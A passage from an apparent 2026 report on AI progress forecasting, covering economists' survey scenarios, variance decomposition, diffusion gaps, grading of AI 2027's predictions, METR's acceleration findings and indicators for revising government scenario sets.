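| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Rapid progress would leave the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast, but growth of 3.5% is not historically unusual, since growth averaged about 4% between 1951 and 1973.

Economists most often attributed these modest figures to slow and uneven diffusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the years needed to build power plants and data centres. The last row of the table is consistent with slow diffusion, because even if AI can outperform every freelance programmer by 2030, the median economist expects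 it to assist with only about a quarter of working hours.

AI experts also disagreed about AI's effects. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them expected growth of 3.1% or less by 2050, and another quarter expected 10% or more, although they had all read the same description.

### Dividing up the disagreement

The researchers then estimated how much of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement about pace. For several outcomes, economists had given low, middle and high estimates, both overall and for the rapid scenario. This let the researchers separate each economist's uncertainty from differences between economists. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios and compared the result with the rapid one.

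They divided the variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts. Two parts come from disagreement between people about the chance of rapid progress and about what the economy would do in a given AI scenario. The other two come from each person's own uncertainty about those same questions. The table gives each part as a percentage of the total for economists.

| Outcome | Disagreement about the economy, given the AI | Disagreement about pace | Own uncertainty about the economy, given the AI | Own uncertainty about pace |
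|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 78.7 | 4.9 |
| Growth, 2050 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 75.3 | 5.0 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 3.0 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 39.7 | 0.2 | 56.7 | 3.5 |
| Median household income, 2030 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 0.1 |
| Median household income, 2050 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 0.0 |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 15.3 | 0.2 | 81.0 | 3.4 |
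| Unemployment, 2050 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 73.7 | 0.9 |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 80.1 | 5.6 |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 79.0 | 1.8 |

For every outcome, economists disagree far more about what a given level of AI capability would do than about how likely that level is. The same is true among AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The researchers concluded that Cunningham was wrong about the main source of disagreement. But by far the largest part of the total uncertainty is each economist's own uncertainty about the economy.

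The method could have produced a result that supported Cunningham. In an example the researchers invented, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, but both expect rapid progress to bring growth of 6–8% instead of about 2%. Disagreement about pace then contributes 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects only about 3%.

The researchers acknowledge that each scenario combined several kinds of AI. Two respondents who accepted rapid progress might have imagined robots with different abilities, and the method would count that as disagreement about the economy. The researchers think this had a limited effect because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed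 prominently.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress was, but their median growth forecasts for 2030 differ by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that separating the scenarios would attribute about another 2% of the total variance to disagreement about pace, which is still far less than 16%.

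A more serious problem is that "disagreement about the economy" includes disagreement about matters that have little to do with AI, such as immigration and recessions. About two-thirds of the 16.1% for growth in 2030 comes from the merged slow and moderate scenario. The rest comes from the rapid scenario and is still many times larger than the 0.3% for pace. The results from this sample therefore count against Cunningham's claim, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of highly capable AI than the headline finding implies.

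Cunningham may still be right about the published forecasts, which were based on very different assumptions about what AI could do. The survey's respondents disagreed even though they were all asked to assume the same capabilities.

### Why changing the odds makes little difference

Two cases can approximate the average economist's view. Suppose growth is 3.5% with rapid progress, which has a 14% chance, and 2.3% otherwise. Expected growth is then (0.14 × 3.5%) + (0.86 × 2.3%), or about 2.5%. The table also shows what happens if the chance of rapid progress doubles, or if its effect is larger. The 8.4% is close to the top of the economists' range for 2050, which growth has a 10% chance of exceeding in their combined forecasts. The 30% is roughly the growth that some economists think full automation could bring.

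| Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid: 3.5% | Growth if rapid: 8.4% | Growth if rapid: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 28% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 10.1% |

In the first column, doubling the chance of rapid progress adds less than 0.2 points. Keeping the chance at 14% but raising growth in the rapid case to 8.4% adds about 0.7. Similarly, when the institute ran a shorter version of the survey with its regular expert panel in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but still expected growth of 2.5% to 2030.

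In the last column, however, where rapid progress is assumed to bring 30% growth, doubling the chance of rapid progress adds almost four points. Anyone who expects effects that large therefore has good reason to care about pace.

### If rapid progress meant superintelligence

The survey's rapid scenario describes AI that can compete with and surpass the best people, including agents that run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive would. The scenario stops well short of superintelligence, so the results don't show what economists would expect if AI reached that level.

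Disagreement about pace would matter more if the gap in growth between the rapid scenario and the others were larger, because its contribution to variance grows with the square of that gap. The gap was only about one percentage point for 2030, and a ten-point gap would make the contribution a hundred times as large. With a gap of about seven points, disagreement about pace would contribute as much as disagreement about the economy does now. But disagreement about the economy would probably grow too, since people would disagree more about what superintelligence would do. The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the forecasts, to stop a few outliers from dominating, and this limits the influence of the people who expect the most from AI.

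*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), a reply to the survey, argues that the rapid scenario should have much larger effects than economists expected. They expected it to add only 1.5 percentage points to growth by 2050 compared with the slow scenario. Cunningham considers the rapid scenario close to his own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do every task any human can, including physical work through robots. His objection suggests that people disagree about the economics as well as the AI, though he allows that some economists may define AGI differently.

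Cunningham imagines 100 million AIs that can each replace a worker, with the number doubling every year. If labour accounts for two-thirds of income, doubling the labour supply multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59%. His draft puts the increase at only a third, but either figure is far above normal annual growth. The extra output pays for more machines and buildings, so before long the economy doubles every year.

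He then considers the objection that adoption could take decades. If it takes twenty years to close half the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce with AI, about 3.4% of the gap closes each year. With potential output doubling annually, actual output still grows by 3% in the first year, 10% in the second, 21% in the third and 55% in the fifth. If AI instead raises potential output once, by 20%, the same lag limits the extra growth to 0.7 points in the first year and less after that. A long lag can therefore keep growth low after a single improvement, but not for long if potential output keeps doubling.

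The weak assumption is that the economy can always close the same share of the gap. Growth of 55% in a year would require building factories and power plants and issuing permits faster than any country has. If builders couldn't keep up, the lag would lengthen as the potential grew. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth, but he thinks regulation would limit it less because the rewards for avoiding it would become enormous.

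Restrepo (2025) finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, long-run growth depends on how fast computing power expands. The speed of building computing capacity would then matter a great deal, even if every office had adopted AI.

### Evidence from 2026

The clearest recent evidence of a lag between capability and output comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps.

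Programmers are among AI's most enthusiastic users, so reluctance to adopt it can't explain most of this gap. In a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow, 78.5% of developers said they used AI in their work. Most of the delay comes between adoption and finished products, while companies go through the kind of reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. The study doesn't show whether the delay is temporary. Releases may catch up once companies change how they work, and some of the extra code may have improved existing products.

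New AI capabilities have an impact sooner inside AI companies, because a company that uses AI to improve its next model doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt anything. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that AI can have a large effect on research long before it raises national productivity much. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that a few adopters can matter more than all the rest, although research has its own bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

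Some harms also need very little diffusion. A criminal could use AI to steal patient records from a hospital that has not adopted it. Widespread adoption might even reduce this risk by giving the hospital better defences. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both teams agree that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, even though hardly anyone outside the company would be using the AI.

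Scenario writers can treat diffusion as the main driver of AI's effect on jobs and growth over the next few years, at least while AI falls short of strong AGI. For cyberattacks and automated AI research, the pace of capability progress is the better starting point.

### Separating adoption from capability

The economists' median forecasts fit the Government Office for Science's assumption that higher capability mostly brings higher adoption. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 8% of working hours in 2030 if AI progress was slow, 13% if it was moderate and 24% if it was rapid. But the strength of the link is much less certain, since economists expected AI to assist with 62% of hours by 2050 if progress was rapid, while superforecasters expected 33%.

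Even if the assumption is right on average, it excludes futures that officials may need for testing. In the office's 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, so none has very capable AI that most employers do not use. The 2023 set included one such scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use.

Scenario writers can vary capability pace and diffusion separately by choosing a date for the capability and then a delay before people use it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a suitable delay, the "diffusion gap", as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. The dates below are invented.

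| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI does half of them after a 2-year gap | AI does half of them after a 15-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2031 | 2044 |
| 2040 | 2042 | 2055 |

A scenario with early capability and a long gap before wide adoption reaches mass automation of office work in 2044, and one with late capability and a short gap reaches it in 2042. A labour ministry might plan for both in much the same way, though the change would probably be more sudden in the second. A cyber security agency would have to treat them very differently, because attackers could have AI with this capability from 2029 in the first but only from 2040 in the second.

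A single adoption score can also hide who is using the AI. AI companies might use a new model on the day they finish it, criminals within months and hospitals after ten years. A scenario should at least describe AI use inside AI companies separately from use in the rest of the economy. The writer also has to decide whether slow adoption slows later capability progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or whether companies can keep improving AI without wide adoption.

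The British office could start by adding a scenario that keeps the AI of Transformation Economy but lowers adoption from 5 to 2. Its writers would need to explain what holds employers back. For example, if insurers refuse to cover AI's mistakes, hospitals and law firms may wait years to adopt AI, but AI companies could keep using the same models for research.

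## Checking a scenario's pace against events

Some of a scenario's dates will pass while people are still using it. Readers can then compare what the scenario described for those dates with what happened, estimate how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario, and shift the remaining dates to match.

### Turning missed dates into a ratio

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe the method in four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events still roughly follow it, and if they do, make the forecast faster or slower. The third step matters because a ratio means little once events no longer follow the trajectory. For example, if a war had closed most chip factories, stretching the dates in a scenario about rapid growth in chips would teach us little.

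Suppose a scenario published in January 2026 has AI's time horizon doubling every three months, from 1 hour to 16 hours within a year. It also has an Automated Coder arriving in January 2028, 24 months after publication. In January 2027 the horizon turns out to be 8 hours. It has doubled three times instead of four, so AI has advanced at 75% of the scenario's pace. Dividing 24 by 0.75 moves the Automated Coder to month 32, or September 2028.

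The calculation measures progress in doublings because the predicted trend is exponential. Measuring it in hours instead (7 gained out of a predicted 15) would give a ratio of 47% and move the milestone to month 51. Stretching the dates also assumes that AI will stay at 75% of the scenario's pace. If it returned to full pace in January 2027, the remaining 15 months of the story would take 15 real months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in month 27.

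For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a ratio of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Assuming that the ratio stays constant can matter as much as the ratio itself. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, the end of their stretched takeoff moved from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

### *AI 2027* after sixteen months

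In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. The table gives some of the results. SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real software bugs.

| Quantity | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
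| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A rising curve, first published with an error | 66% of the pace of the published curve, 104% of the corrected one |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | About where the authors had first thought it started |

SWE-bench scores rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, about a fifth of the expected gain, while revenue was slightly ahead of its prediction. There is no natural way to average the two. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, then across them, and settled on about 65% of the predicted pace, though some of their category-based averages went as low as 58%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative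 than capability. A milestone predicted 24 months out would therefore move to between month 29 and month 41, depending on the average used.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate from 65% to roughly 70–90%. It had left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions because they were old, and the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Dropping the SWE-bench prediction, one of the worst misses, probably raised the average, while dropping computing power, which had been mostly on pace, may have lowered it. The increase is therefore poor evidence that AI progress sped up between the two gradings.

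The project's biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The project says AI has become much more prominent anyway and that it may have chosen the wrong measure. That may be right, but people who grade their own forecasts are more likely to question a measure after a bad result than after a good one.

Other misses have little to do with speed. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips. The project thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. It also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic are as secure as the story's leading company, which could by then withstand criminal hackers and disloyal staff. In February, the project estimated that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, compared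 with three to nine months in the story. A slower timeline might explain China's late response, but not the closer race among American companies.

The overall ratio can also hide the metric that matters most. In August, AI's speed-up of research was much further behind the *AI 2027* schedule than most other metrics. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of schedule. Research probably didn't speed up that much in three months, so at least one of the estimates was probably far off. Either way, a reader who had applied the 70–90% ratio to the start of the intelligence explosion would have predicted too late a date.

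A reader of the February grading asked how the authors could grade their prediction about the leading company's advantage without naming that company. Another reader, who would have guessed 75–80%, found the grade fair. Outside graders have less reason to be lenient than forecasters grading themselves. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result later.

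### Forecasts that were too slow

Most other forecasters did worse than *AI 2027*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that anyone who took what these leaders predicted for six months ahead and expected it in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

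| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in combined annual revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
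| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it on both benchmarks, for two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models score very low can be nearly solved two years later.

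The underestimates were mostly of capability and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. These errors are a reason for scenario writers to speed up AI progress before they speed up the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake about time horizons in spring 2026. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected it to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

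Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate. If the horizon had doubled every four months, the recent rate, it would have passed six hours by December, as Todd predicted. The median expert also gave an eight-hour horizon by 2030 only a 50% chance. Starting from the Mythos result, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. One model being above the trend is unlikely to explain a difference of about three years.

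### A slow branch that mathematics overtook

Scenario sets can become outdated just as quickly. In the set that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, AI at the lowest capability level can't drive breakthroughs by itself in 2030. In September, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

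Computer science followed in October, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on to argue that certain problems take very long to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation and stated that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and related to the P versus NP problem (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). In these two fields, AI had passed the office's lowest level for 2030 within five months.

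The two fields are closely related, so success in both is only slightly stronger evidence about biology or engineering than success in one. Both also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof, while a new drug proposed by an AI still has to go through a trial. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that AI did poorly on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

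The office's two slow stories could still mostly come true. AI progress slows after 2028 in both, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't contradict them. Robots and office software may still be at their lowest level in 2030. But AI will keep its ability to prove theorems, so the office needs to raise the lowest level in mathematics and theoretical computer science, then consider what else changes if breakthroughs in those fields continue. For example, officials in the slow stories might have to replace some encryption methods sooner.

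### Faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, METR published two findings that suggest AI progress in general has accelerated. For the first, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

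Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. One explanation METR considers for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth.

Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who sees only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hasn't changed. The scores of unreleased models make that much harder to believe. A government that relies on public scores may therefore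 notice an acceleration months late.

The second finding concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

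gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that this was a one-off recovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. On the old trend, two years of progress would lower loss by 0.044, but nine months at the new rate lower it by about 0.12. A backlog could explain the whole drop only if the old trend was unusually slow, which is plausible if pretraining had stalled. The next few models should help settle the question, because a recovery would end and a lasting acceleration would not.

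Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). At 15 points a year, that gap equals almost a year and a half of progress.

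Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. Loss falling seven times faster is therefore not a reason to make AI progress seven times faster in a scenario.

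### Which indicators to watch

An indicator is useful if it would soon look different in different branches. The hardest branches to tell apart are often steady progress at a new, faster rate and progress that keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. A pair of straight lines fit those three best, which suggests that the pace increased once, whereas a takeoff would require further increases.

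The table lists possible signs for a scenario set with a slow branch and a takeoff branch. The numbers are based on recent rates, so a writer should update them whenever the set is updated.

| Indicator | If progress slows | If AI takes off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises by well under 15 points a year | Rises by well over 15 points, and by more each year | Public scores leave out unreleased models |
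| Coding uplift inside AI companies | Stays near its present level | The gain doubles in less than five months | Often relies on employees' own estimates |
| Pretraining loss | Falls at about the rate before 2026 | Keeps falling at the 2026 rate or faster | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
| AI-designed tests for AI | METR's staff still find none useful | METR's staff use them routinely | Only one kind of judgement |
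| Leading company's revenue | Grows much less than fivefold a year | May hardly change at first | Misses AI that a company uses only internally |

One indicator is rarely enough to check a scenario's pace, because indicators can disagree. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what *AI 2027* implied for the end of 2026, including annual revenue of $55 billion for the leading company and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. Anthropic's revenue was already around $65 billion in September, according to Todd, which alone would suggest that events were ahead of the scenario. But the time horizon measured in May was only 3 hours, which would suggest that they were far behind. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

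Lorica plans to track how much of the work on new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. The first would help distinguish a takeoff from fast but steady progress. The second is weak evidence about pace, but it would help distinguish a dangerous takeoff from a well-controlled one, which matters for a set with only one fast scenario.

### How often to revise a set

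The UK Government Office for Science drew up its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced it in June 2026. By its figures, the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase between the two sets. If the office again waited almost three years, it would publish the next set in 2029, a year before the scenarios end.

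Departments use the British set as a shared baseline. If it were rewritten every few months, they could end up testing their plans against different versions, which would make the plans hard to compare. A reasonable compromise is to check the indicators every quarter and rewrite the stories once a year, or sooner if events contradict a branch. Between rewrites, the writers can publish dated corrections to the starting levels without changing the branches. In November 2026, for example, the British office could have published a one-page note raising its lowest capability level for mathematics and theoretical computer science, and kept its five stories until the following summer.
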